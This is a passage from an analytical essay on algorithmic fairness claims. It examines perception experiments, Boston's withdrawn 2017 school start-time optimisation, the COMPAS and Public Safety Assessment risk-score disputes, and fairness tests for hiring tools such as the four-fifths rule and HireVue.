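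Ratings may also be a poor guide to what people do. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, in *Trust in Fair Algorithms*, measured whether people actually followed a model's advice. Their 103 participants estimated how likely it was that an anonymous person in American census data had a job, then saw a model's prediction and could change their estimate. The researchers calculated how far people moved towards the model:

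$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{|\text{new estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

They capped this weight at 1. Someone who starts at 40%, sees a prediction of 80% and moves to 60% has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

Half of the experiment used a model that was about 79% accurate for both men and women. The other half used one that was 82% accurate for men and 79% for women. Participants saw a chart of their model's accuracy by gender. The average weight was 0.52 for the equal model and 0.48 for the unequal one. After participants learned the person's gender and could revise again, it was 0.41 for the equal model and 0.45 for the unequal one. Neither difference was statistically significant, and a fuller analysis found no clear effect of fairness.

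The pilot's choice of models is more interesting than its results. The equal model was no more accurate for women and less accurate for men, so it achieved equality only by making more mistakes. Anyone who relied on it more because it was equally accurate for both would have trusted a fairness metric too much. Cerrato and colleagues plan a larger experiment, which could show whether people do this.

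### Which kind of fairness?

A company can't win everyone's approval by satisfying one metric if people want different kinds of fairness. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019) asked people how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates. The officer could give everything to the applicant with the better rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split would be about $31,800 and $18,200.

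Participants generally rated the proportional split as fairest. In the first experiment, with 200 people, they always rated it as fairer than an equal split. They also rated it as fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate when the rates were 55% and 50%, or 70% and 40%, but not clearly so when the rates were further apart. In the second experiment, 1,800 people learned each applicant's race. When the rates were 70% and 40%, they preferred an equal split to giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate only if that applicant was white. Saxena and colleagues interpret their results as some support for affirmative action.

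They associate the proportional split with a definition they call calibrated fairness, which differs from the calibration that Kleinberg and colleagues studied. But other definitions in the experiment can also permit that split, and participants never saw the definitions. The results therefore show which outcome participants liked, but not which definition they would endorse. A bank that must approve or refuse each applicant also can't offer the proportional split, the outcome participants liked best.

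In other experiments, people favored other definitions of fairness. Starke and colleagues describe one by Srivastava and colleagues in which demographic parity best matched most people's choices, for predictions of both crime and skin cancer. In another, by Harrison and colleagues, people preferred a bail algorithm with equal false positive rates to one with equal accuracy. These results don't suggest that the public has a single definition in mind for researchers to discover.

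People's preferences also change when they learn more about the groups. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, were interested in groups whose underlying risks differ. They worried that base rates would confuse participants, so they showed how accurate a separate cancer-prediction model was for each of two races. In one question, the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B. Participants then rated three possible systems for everyone:

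| System | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the better model | 88% | 88% |
| Matches the average | 83% | 83% |
| Keeps the difference | 88% | 78% |

Participants preferred systems with equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed, the system that kept the difference received the highest average rating. This preference is strange because matching the better model would help Race B without hurting Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models as a reference point and saw the difference as legitimate. Participants may also have doubted that a system could reach 88% for both groups. The evidence that they preferred unequal accuracy was fairly weak when the alternative was the best equal option, and stronger when it was the average.

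The apparent cause of the difference also mattered. When the group with better predictions had more training data, participants showed no clear preference among the systems. They were more inclined to keep the difference when the group with worse predictions had more data, so a shortage of data couldn't explain the difference. These participants seem to have considered why the difference existed before deciding whether to remove it, as Cooper and Abrams want researchers to do.

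The sample was unusual, however. Only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey finished it and passed the attention and consistency checks. Most of them rated their knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. They may have questioned the numbers because they knew how such numbers are produced, and we can't tell from the survey whether a city councillor would do the same. The survey also varied the models' accuracy but never showed how common cancer was in each group, so it didn't test how people react to a difference in underlying risk.

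### The comparison that would settle more

The strongest evidence is for the plain fairness claim, which raised support in both of Lima and colleagues' experiments. Many studies have tested whether people trust algorithms more than humans, but the results are mixed. One small experiment supports the idea that equations impress people, and it did not concern fairness. Together, these findings do not establish the authority claim, because a person who likes fair treatment and is impressed by equations might still distrust an equation that defines fairness.

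Some researchers expect that distrust. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) warn that systems may satisfy a technical definition of fairness and still seem unjust to the people they affect. They draw on a psychological theory that people may examine information carefully or rely on superficial cues, depending on their motivation and how much the matter concerns them. A fairness metric could therefore reassure a busy official but not a defendant. The researchers have not tested this yet, but they plan experiments linking formal definitions to perceptions in a later phase of their project.

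A direct test would keep the system the same and change only what people are told about its fairness. Participants could all read about the same bail score and its effects on defendants. Some would see no fairness claim, some would read that the score treats groups equally, some would read that sentence with the error rates, and some would read it with a formula that adds no information. If the formula raised acceptance above the sentence alone, that would be good evidence for the authority claim. If acceptance were the same with and without the formula, that would suggest that people care about fair treatment and are indifferent to the mathematics.

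The experimenter could also vary who vouches for the score, which neither Lima and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues did. An independent auditor deserves more trust than the vendor, so people who believed both equally would be giving the vendor's certificate too much weight. Asking participants whether the county should release most defendants by default would bear on the displacement claim, since people who had seen the formula might feel less need for any other reform.

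## Boston's school timetable: an optimised plan that parents rejected

Most people in those experiments had little to lose, but in 2017 Boston families faced new school hours for their own children, set by solving an optimisation problem that had fairness as one of its aims. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had designed new bus routes for the school district and then new hours for its 125 schools. The district kept the routing method but withdrew the new hours within weeks of announcing them.

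### Why one school's hours affect another's

A school bus carries students for one school at a time, but it can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times. After dropping off students for a 7:30 start, it can collect students for an 8:30 start and then for a 9:30 start. If all three schools started at 8:30, the district would need three buses. Changing one school's start time can therefore force the district to change others or pay for more buses.

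Boston's school buses cost around $2,000 per student per year, the highest figure in the country, according to *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*, a 2019 article on the local government news site Route Fifty. Parents choose from a list of about ten schools, so some schools draw students from more than 20 zip codes. In 1990 the district sorted its schools into three tiers, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and promised to rotate the tiers every five years. MIT researchers Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) report in *From School Buses to Start Times* that it never did, and that most schools still had their 1990 hours.

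Those hours suited some families much better than others. About 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although American paediatricians recommend 8:30 or later for teenagers. Elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. The local public broadcaster GBH reported in *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) that 10% of white elementary students started before 8:00, compared with 27% of Latino and 31% of Black students.

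### Routing the buses

The MIT team won the district's competition to find a better way of planning routes. Their program first assigns each student to a stop within walking distance, using as few stops as possible. It then joins the stops into trips and produces several alternative sets of trips for each school, some of which use fewer buses but have longer rides. Next, it picks one set for each school so that buses can move easily from one school to another. Finally, it works out a full day's schedule for every bus.

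Alternatives matter because the cheapest set of trips for one school may use buses that another school needs. In simulations, giving the program two alternatives per school instead of one reduced the number of buses by 20%.

Bertsimas and colleagues found a solution for Boston that used 530 buses, compared with 650 for the routes staff had drawn by hand. The district removed only 50 buses in the first year to ease the transition, which saved about $5 million. The average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. But dozens of drivers lost their jobs, and officials expected some buses to be more crowded, according to GBH's *What back to school looks like to Mayor Walsh and Superintendent Chang* (2017).

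In 2019 the program was in its third year of use, and staff still adjusted its routes by hand. The 74, an education news site, reported around 620 buses after two years, so the fleet seems to have stayed well above the 530 that the researchers thought possible. Even so, this part of the project fits Sarewitz and Nelson's rules for technological fixes fairly well. Drivers had reason to object, but most people would agree that fewer buses are better if nobody's ride gets longer.

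### Choosing the hours

Even with only three possible start times, 125 schools have more than $10^{59}$ possible timetables, far too many to work out bus routes for each. The researchers needed a quick estimate of a timetable's cost, so they scored each pair of trips by how well one bus could do both. The score is −1 if the bus can begin the second trip at once, and rises to 0 as the gap between the trips approaches a set limit. With a 40-minute limit, for example, a 10-minute gap scores −0.75. Timetables with lower totals need fewer buses.

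They expressed the district's other goals in the same form and added everything together:

$$\text{total cost} = \sum_{\alpha} \eta_\alpha \sum_{S,S'} c^{\alpha}_{S,\,t_S,\,S',\,t_{S'}}$$

Here $t_S$ is the start time of school $S$, and $c^{\alpha}$ is how badly a pair of schools with those start times does on goal $\alpha$. Policymakers choose the weight $\eta_\alpha$, which represents how much that goal matters. The computer starts from any timetable, picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while keeping all the other schools' times fixed, and repeats this until it can no longer lower the total. This doesn't guarantee the best possible timetable, so it helps to run the search from several starting points.

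The goals came from a consultation that the district began in 2016. The district wanted as many high school students as possible to start after 8:00 and as few elementary students as possible to finish after 4:00. It also wanted to give priority to schools with many special education students, to spend less on buses and more on classrooms, and to meet all these goals equitably.

The method also lets a district penalise inequity by squaring the difference between the average hardship scores for two sets of schools. If the hours give one neighbourhood's schools an average score of 0.6 and another's 0.2, the penalty is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. If both averages are 0.6, the penalty is zero, so equal hardship counts as perfectly fair.

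The formula could have accommodated avoiding very early starts for young children and limiting how much any school's hours changed, but the district did not list either as a goal. Under the plan the district chose, the share of high school students starting before 8:00 would have fallen from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. The district would have saved another $12 million a year, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a later paper on the project. But 85% of schools would have had new hours, and the median change would have been an hour.

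The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district. Their chart comparing a few of them labels the district's choice "Optimal", though it was optimal only for a particular set of weights. This supports the optimum claim better than the papers by Hardt and Corbett-Davies do, because here the researchers used the word to distinguish one policy from its rivals without naming the goal it serves.

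### What the survey could measure

In autumn 2016 the district asked parents and staff to rate eleven start times, from 7:00 to 9:30, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled each person's answers so that their favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite 0. They then averaged the scores for each school, giving parents' scores twice the weight of staff's. Rescaling prevents people who give only high or only low marks from distorting the average, but it also hides how strongly people feel. A parent whose ratings ran from 3 to 5 counted the same as one whose ratings ran from 1 to 7.

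The survey received answers from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff, according to Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a slide presentation to the School Committee, which governs the district. Start times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular. But at one large elementary school, where 76 parents answered, every possible time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. The researchers also calculated that even a slight rise in average satisfaction would require many more buses. The district therefore stopped trying to maximise satisfaction and focused on its broader goals. One slide quotes a parent who suggested taking parents' preferences "largely off the table".

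The survey didn't support such a strong conclusion. The fact that one parent in 76 likes a 7:00 start doesn't make 7:00 as acceptable as 8:15. Parents had also rated the times in the abstract, a year before they saw a plan. If Lindblom was right that people discover their values by choosing between particular policies, many parents could not yet have known how they would feel about the plan.

Survey response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that the survey could not show whether parents' work schedules led richer and poorer households to prefer different start times for their younger children. That question became central to the civil rights groups' case against the plan.

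The slides also describe a consultation that reached about 20,000 people, but roughly half of that total is website visits. About 300 community members attended the district's 17 events.

### The vote and the protest

In December 2017 the School Committee voted unanimously for a policy that future timetables should optimise the district's goals. Later start times for teenagers and lower spending on buses are easy to support when nobody has to say which elementary schools will open at 7:15. When the district released the hours for each school, families could see who would be worse off.

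By 11 December, more than 5,300 people had signed an online petition. *Angry elementary-school parents to descend on School Committee meeting en masse* (adamg, 2017), published on a local news site, reported parents' complaint that the changes, "spit out overnight last week by computers at MIT", were too extreme for young children. More than 80 people then signed up to complain at a committee meeting. One mother said the district had asked parents what they wanted and then done what it wanted. Antonia Rodriguez, a single mother of five, asked who would pay for after-school programmes that she already couldn't afford.

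The superintendent, Tommy Chang, defended the plan as fairer, telling the mostly white audience that the old hours had favoured white children. With the new hours, just under half of the elementary students in each racial group would start before 8:00. Some parents jeered or booed. "Your algorithm does not value our kids," a mother told officials at a protest meeting, according to an account republished by the parents' group QUEST.

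At the meeting, an official defended an algorithm's output by pointing to an equal result across groups, and the audience did not give way. This counts against the authority claim, at least for people with a lot at stake. The mathematics may have impressed the School Committee more. The researchers credit their method for the unanimous vote, but the members could have voted the same way simply because they liked the goals.

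The district dropped the plan on 22 December. Chang wrote to families that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", as quoted in GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017).

### Was it a political dispute or a defence of privilege?

One explanation is that the district mistook a political conflict for a computational problem. The researchers' paper partly supports this. They hoped that leaders could rely on "an objective standard agreed upon by the community" instead of the "political whims of special interest groups", and wrote that the protesters' concerns could be added to the model as further objectives. But the community had agreed only on general aims, and residents were still arguing about what a "better" timetable should mean. The computer could stop when it found no better timetable, but planners, as Rittel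 and Webber describe them, have no such stopping rule.

Officials told parents that elementary schools had to start earlier to control transport costs, but the plan went further and would have cut those costs by $12 million a year. A smaller saving would have left money for more buses, which would probably have meant fewer early starts.

The computation was still necessary. Boston had been trying to change its start times for decades and could not seriously consider a new timetable without knowing what the buses would cost.

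The other explanation is that the existing timetable was unfair, as the model showed, and more advantaged families defended it. Joi Ito, of MIT's Media Lab, adopted this view in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, an article for Wired. He had first opposed the plan, and signed a newspaper article arguing that people should blame the priorities officials had set, not the algorithm. The researchers then asked for a meeting and showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all were white, in a district where white families make up about 15%. He concluded that the new hours were much better for most people, and that the families who would have gained had probably paid less attention than those who would have lost.

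The district's figures for elementary students support part of this account:

| Starting before 8:00 | Old timetable | New timetable | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| White students | 10% | just under 50% | almost 40 points |
| Latino students | 27% | just under 50% | almost 23 points |
| Black students | 31% | just under 50% | almost 19 points |

White families had the most to lose, but the plan would have closed the racial gap by giving more children of every group an early start. Judged by the gap alone, the plan would look like a great improvement, even though the share of Black children starting before 8:00 would have risen by more than half.

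The Boston branch of the NAACP and two other organisations made a stronger objection in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*. They supported later hours for high schools, but pointed out that more than two thirds of Black and Latino elementary students, and almost 80% of Asian ones, would start before 8:00 or after 9:00. They argued that parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours, so a school day that ends at 1:15 or 1:55 is harder for them to manage. Giving each group an equal share of early starts would therefore burden families of colour more. The NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee added in a second statement, Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times*, that the district should not balance its transport budget at the expense of its youngest children.

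Ito was right that the old timetable was unfair, but he doesn't mention these groups in his article, and a photograph of protesters is weak evidence about everyone who objected. Privilege may explain much of the anger, but that doesn't answer the objection about low-wage parents. Withdrawing the plan did not help those parents much, since it kept the old hours, which Chang said still contained "institutional inequities", according to WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*.

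Ito also concedes that parents did not know all the factors in the calculation, and that the possible gains sounded vague compared with the changes to their own mornings. In 2018 the Boston Globe published a simulation that let readers vary the importance of cost, parents' preferences and students' health. Abebe and colleagues hope formalisation will open this kind of public debate, but the Globe published its simulation after the district had dropped the plan.

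### Delayed or dropped?

Readers of *Optimizing schools’ start time and bus routes* (2019) could easily miss that the plan was withdrawn. The published abstract ends with the unanimous vote and leaves out the withdrawal. The January 2019 manuscript mentions "protests by some families" and describes the plan as delayed while the district adjusts the weights and constraints. That description was reasonable in December 2017, when a city councillor and the NAACP also spoke of taking more time, but it was less accurate a year later. In June 2018, WBUR's *Boston Public Schools Superintendent Tommy Chang Stepping Down* (2018) had described the proposal as "ultimately scrapped" and listed it among the controversial decisions of a superintendent who was leaving three years into a five-year contract.

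The later paper on the project is more direct. Its abstract gives the 85% figure and the median change of an hour, and states that the district did not implement the plan because of strong opposition. The first paper gives savings of up to $18 million, and the second gives an additional $12 million. These figures roughly agree if the larger one includes the $5 million already saved on routes.

### What happened next in Boston and San Francisco

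Boston eventually changed its school hours. By spring 2025 almost all its schools started at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that most buses could make three runs each morning, according to the City of Boston's *Next Steps to Build on Boston Public Schools Transportation Progress Announcement*. Mayor Michelle Wu, who had opposed the 2017 plan as president of the City Council, presented this as progress. The district had set the same three tiers in 1990. In the MIT team's simulations, letting the middle schools in the sequence start at varied times would have saved only another 1% to 2%. The city credits the tiers, new contracts, better staffing and a commercial navigation app for the best punctuality since the pandemic, with 94% of morning buses on time in March 2025. The announcement gives no figures for which students now start at 7:30. Parents were still complaining about late buses at a hearing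 a year later, according to *Boston Public School parents rail about late school buses at hearing* (Wintersmith, 2026).

Delarue and Martin tried a different process in San Francisco. With Zhen Lian, they built an interactive tool that helped the district change the hours of all 133 schools in 2021, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). Principals, parents and transport staff could explore what was feasible and compare schedules before the district chose one. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), which uses San Francisco as a test case for AI assistants, attributes Boston's failure to people feeling excluded from the process.

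The comparison suggests that involving people earlier helps, but San Francisco had other advantages. A state law required later starts, and the city's schools were teaching online at the time, which Delarue called a chance to "start with a clean slate" in UVA Darden's *Optimization for School Schedules*. Boston's officials had to persuade families to give up school hours they were already using.

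## Fairness claims in defence of court risk scores and hiring tests

Boston's parents could fill a meeting, and the school district gave way within weeks. People awaiting trial or looking for work rarely have that much power, so a fairness claim might better protect a system used in courts or hiring. The dispute over court risk scores is better documented than the one over hiring tests. It began with software that was fair by one metric and unfair by another.

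### COMPAS and two ways of counting mistakes

Courts were using risk scores before there was much evidence about whether the scores were fair. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed research from before March 2013 on 19 tools used in the United States. For most tools they found only one or two American studies of accuracy, often by the tools' developers. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to ProPublica's 2016 story, reports that Desmarais could find no substantial body of American research on racial bias in the scores. Fairness metrics can therefore have played little part in persuading courts to adopt them.

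COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, partly from their answers to a questionnaire. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica got the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. It kept only those scored before trial and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

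| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored medium or high, among those not rearrested | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Scored low, among those rearrested | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rearrested, among those scored medium or high | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the false alarms and missed reoffenders in the first two rows. Northpointe preferred a measure like the one in the last row, which shows that a medium or high score was about equally reliable for both races. In a published reply, ProPublica summarised Northpointe's defence as saying that the test was informative because it did better than a coin flip, and unbiased because it sorted both groups correctly at about the same rate. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy the judges who use the test, but that a defendant wrongly marked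 as a future criminal would see it very differently.

Both sides calculated correctly, and the proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues explain how that was possible. But *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) explains that a mistake in assembling the data raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff only to people who were not rearrested, so it kept too many people who were. The mistake distorts the last row of the table but has little effect on the error rates in the first two rows. It also inflates the base rates of 51% and 39% that Chouldechova took from the same records, though her theorem requires only that the two rates differ.

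Northpointe's metric gave the company a respectable answer, but it didn't end the criticism. Courts kept using COMPAS. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) considered only systems still in use for *Against Predictive Optimization*, and COMPAS was one of the eight they selected for close study. However, courts had adopted COMPAS before it needed defending, and they may have kept it because it was cheap, familiar or already under contract.

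The metric may also have helped Northpointe less directly. *Legal Algorithms and Solutionism* (Mölders, 2021) describes an argument by Peter Müller and Nikolaus Pöchhacker, two scholars of science and technology, that the whole dispute had become statistical. In their account, people had stopped asking whether courts should use such scores and asked only how to quantify risk, and both critics and defenders left out whatever they couldn't calculate. If they are right, ProPublica damaged the company's reputation but helped make its kind of product seem normal.

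### A hundred organisations change the question

Müller and Pöchhacker's account fits the researchers who spent the next few years on error rates, but it fits American civil rights groups much less well. In July 2018 more than 100 national, state and local organisations signed a statement of concern about pretrial risk tools, as Route Fifty's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Come Under Fire From Civil Rights Groups* (2018) reported. States such as New Jersey and North Carolina had introduced the tools so that fewer people would have to pay money bail or wait in jail. The signatories also wanted to end money bail, but they didn't want risk scores to replace it.

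Their reasons had little to do with the choice between ProPublica's fairness metric and Northpointe's. In The Leadership Conference Education Fund's *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*, Monique Dixon of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund argues that biased policing makes Black and Brown people look riskier in the data. David Robinson of Upturn, a group that studies technology and justice, asks "risk of what?" and points out that records of failed drug tests and missed court dates can't show who will flee or hurt someone. A score could satisfy either metric and still be open to both objections.

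The Brooklyn Community Bail Fund, which pays bail for people who can't afford it, reported that New York City's risk tool had rated 88% of its clients a moderate to high risk of flight and not recommended them for release, yet 95% made all their court dates. If both figures describe the same clients, at least 83 of every 100 got that rating and still came to court every time. But the fund doesn't say what chance of missing court a "moderate" rating was meant to indicate, and the people it bailed out may have been more reliable than others with the same score.

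One signatory, Hannah Sassaman of the Media Mobilizing Project, a Philadelphia campaign group, complained of hearing for decades that science could cure the system's bias. She listed sentencing guidelines, predictive policing and body cameras as earlier promised cures that had led to more bias. Critics of algorithmic fairness worry that a scientific appearance will make people too trusting, but it made Sassaman suspicious.

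Besides abolition of the tools, the coalition called for fewer arrests, tight limits on pretrial detention and stronger protections at hearings. The Leadership Conference Education Fund wanted most accused people released, and the rest detained only after a thorough adversarial hearing. The statement also included conditions for places that kept the tools, which gave local campaigners something to ask for if they couldn't get the tools abolished.

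The coalition also feared that risk tools would displace other reforms, and objected to them as a substitute for ending money bail. Its objection is stronger evidence than a general worry in an academic paper, because these groups were working on bail reforms. But the press release cites no place that abandoned another reform because it had bought a risk score, and Route Fifty noted that some organisations working to end money bail disagreed with the statement.

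Opinion among reformers shifted against risk tools. According to a note in the *Joint Statement Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019), five organisations of public defenders and defence lawyers endorsed validated risk tools in May 2017. The 2019 statement itself is much more cautious. It warns that the tools fail to address existing racial bias in criminal justice and recommends that outside groups monitor them. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted risk tools, called for their abolition.

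Opponents of pretrial risk assessments can also draw on whatever authority mathematics lends in these disputes. In July 2019, 27 researchers from universities including MIT, Harvard and Princeton signed an open statement against the tools. They wrote that the tools have serious technical flaws and do not accurately measure the risks that judges must consider by law. The Berkman Klein Center's *Technical flaws pretrial risk assessments raise grave concerns* (2019) summarises the statement.

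### The Public Safety Assessment

The tools survived this opposition and in some places spread. The clearest example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Laura and John Arnold's foundation developed partly in response to complaints about products like COMPAS. It is free, and its factors are public. According to Mölders, social scientists chose its nine factors using about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions. Eight concern the current charge and the defendant's record, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates, and the ninth is age. The PSA uses them to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no warning about violence. It does not use race, income, home address or employment.

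Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which helps courts to adopt the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), says that Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide and that it is used hundreds of thousands of times a year across the country. By December 2025 it had reached 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts, according to the *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues (2025), in *Jurisdictional Resource Factors Influencing Adoption and Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment*, describe courts as "increasingly adopting" tools of this kind. Such tools also still have prominent supporters, including the R Street Institute, whose *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* urged lawmakers in October 2026 to require a validated risk assessment at the earliest bail decision, though never as the only basis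 for detention.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put risk assessments first on its list of recommendations and assessments of defendants' needs, such as housing, transport or treatment, second. In this advice at least, the score and the practical help are meant to go together, contrary to what one would expect from the displacement claim.

Promoters of the PSA tend to defend it as validated, which refers mainly to how well it predicts. In slides, the Center for Effective Public Policy (2025) calls it "applicable anywhere in the United States" and "thoroughly validated", citing 500,000 new cases. Fairness is treated as part of validation, and according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research*, the studies also check how accurately the tool predicts for different races and for men and women. That check is closer to Northpointe's standard than to ProPublica's,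 and a tool can pass it while raising many more false alarms about one group than another.

The promise that the PSA works anywhere is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build the tool. Suppose 10 of every 100 people with a violence warning in the original data were later arrested for violence, but only 1 in 100 are in a quieter county. A judge there who detains 100 people because of the warning prevents one violent crime instead of ten, and jails 99 people who would not have been arrested for violence. The New Mexico study calls local validation essential for both accuracy and fairness.

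### Do meetings and training answer the charge of solutionism?

Mölders thinks critics are too quick to treat COMPAS and the PSA as plain cases of solutionism. The charge assumes that the people behind these tools trust technology to do the job alone. To check this, Mölders used thematic analysis, reading what the producers published about themselves and a set of evaluations closely and repeatedly for recurring patterns. The appendix lists 18 research papers and reports. Mölders asked what problems arose after each tool was in use and what solutions people proposed.

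The main problem for COMPAS was fairness, while for the PSA it was getting courts to use the tool properly. The proposed solutions to both were mostly conversations. The statistician Richard Berk and colleagues set out several conflicting definitions of fairness and wrote that stakeholders, not statisticians or computer scientists, must decide between them. They suggested a city council or advisory board might do it. The PSA's promoters went further and organised the conversations themselves. Adopting the tool involves sixteen steps, including training, and a support team adapts it to each court's habits.

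The sociologist Angèle Christin observed courts with risk scores and found that judges made little use of them. In some places the score sheet was placed near the back of a file of a hundred pages or more. Mölders adds that judges resisted numerical aids long before machine learning. Canadian judges showed little interest in a computer system that showed how other courts sentenced, while a similar system in New South Wales, which included training for judges from the start, was well received.

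This fairly corrects one version of the critique. The PSA's promoters clearly didn't believe that a good formula would be enough, and it is wrong to accuse them of ignoring people. They also avoided part of the framing trap that Selbst and colleagues describe, because they treated the judge as part of the system.

The COMPAS half of the argument is weaker. Berk and colleagues are academics who studied risk scores but did not make COMPAS. Mölders gives no example of Northpointe asking defendants or anyone else what fairness should mean, and it is not clear that the proposed deliberation took place. Mölders suggests that Berk may have lost patience waiting for it, since a later paper of his looks for a risk tool that is "almost politically acceptable". One option in that paper is to train the algorithm on white people's records and so treat every defendant as if they were white. Whether or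 not this is a good idea, it is a technical proposal made in place of the deliberation.

The PSA's conversations were about how to use the tool. A judge at a training session can learn what a score of 4 means and why it should not be left unnoticed in the file. The solutionism trap concerns whether the court should have a score at all, and training judges to use one presupposes that it should. The groups that signed the 2018 statement wanted to discuss fewer arrests and a presumption of release. Mölders shows that the makers of risk tools use social methods, but mostly to make a technical remedy work, whereas Morozov objected to choosing that remedy in the first place.

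Mölders concedes that there seemed to be little interest in algorithms or their regulation outside expert circles. The 2018 coalition is a partial exception, since it got its hearing by organising rather than waiting for the designers to invite it.

### Four fifths of a pass rate

American federal agencies adopted a numerical fairness test for hiring, the four-fifths guideline on selection rates, in 1978, long before COMPAS. Suppose 500 men and 500 women take a screening test, and 300 men and 210 women pass. The women's pass rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the guideline's 80% threshold. If 30 more women passed, the ratio would be exactly 80% and the test would meet the guideline.

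Regulators meant the guideline as a first check, and they can still find discrimination when a test meets it. But the ratio is a convenient target for a company that sells tests. The company can calculate it from a trial run before it has any customers, and adjust the questions or the cutoff until the ratio is high enough. Finding out whether the test picks good workers requires tracking the selected applicants for months or years, and there is usually no way to learn how the rejected ones would have done.

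The ratio also does not measure whether the test works. An employer who tossed a coin for each applicant would pass about half of the men and half of the women, for a ratio close to 1. The coin toss would count as almost perfectly fair by this measure, even though it reveals nothing about the applicants. It would also do well on demographic parity, the stricter comparison on which Pymetrics based its advertised proof that its hiring system was unbiased.

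HireVue, which sells software that assesses job candidates, greeted visitors to its website with "Fast. Fair. Flexible." Wang and colleagues looked at what the software predicts, which might be the number of sales for sales staff, whether flight attendants stay a year, or tutors' average rating from clients. Students' ratings of their teachers are notoriously biased, so a model that predicts them accurately will reproduce the bias. An auditor could miss this if pass rates were equal across groups, but the model would still be ranking tutors within each group by how much clients were inclined to like them.

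HireVue's predictions are also only modestly accurate. In published figures, its models rank a randomly chosen good performer above a randomly chosen poor one between 68% and 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. HireVue trains its models on people a company has already hired, who may differ from the applicants the models will assess.

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires a comparison like the four-fifths ratio. Employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor compare selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity, and must publish a summary. An outside audit is an improvement on a vendor's own claims. But the law sets no pass mark, and it doesn't require anyone to show that the tool predicts performance at work, so an employer that hired by coin toss would still get excellent audit results.

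Technology companies also supply tools for making such claims. Fazelpour and Lipton point to IBM's free toolkit of fairness metrics and corrections, which the company said could "examine, report, and mitigate discrimination and bias". They worry that such tools seem to give academic approval to machine learning in areas, including hiring and criminal justice, where the right decision may be not to use it at all.

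Slogans and toolkits show what vendors think employers want to hear, but they are weaker evidence that mathematics impresses employers. A company that fears a discrimination lawsuit will want a good ratio because regulators already use that measure, whether or not its managers think it has much to do with fairness.

### Eight systems and seven shortcomings

Hiring tests and court scores do the same basic job, and Wang and colleagues argue that they fail for the same reasons. They use the term predictive optimisation for systems in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and someone uses that prediction to make a decision about the person. The term excludes software that applies an existing welfare rule and programs that copy how human graders mark essays. Part of the appeal, they suggest, is that predictive optimisation seems to "remove politics from policymaking",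 because the best rule is whichever one predicts most accurately.

To find examples, they went through 387 news reports, papers, web pages and descriptions of modelling contests, including the top 100 results for "algorithm" in the New York Times and papers from NeurIPS 2021. From 47 candidates, they picked eight that were widespread, had serious consequences for people, were still in use and had enough documentation to study. Besides COMPAS and HireVue, the eight include tools that predict child maltreatment, school dropout, loan repayment, suicide, and medical and life insurance risks. Developers generally claimed that these products were accurate, fair and efficient. Upstart, a lending company, promised that "future versions of the model will continue to be fair".

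Wang and colleagues then checked each system for seven shortcomings.

| Shortcoming | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student whom a model expects to drop out may just be moving to another city |
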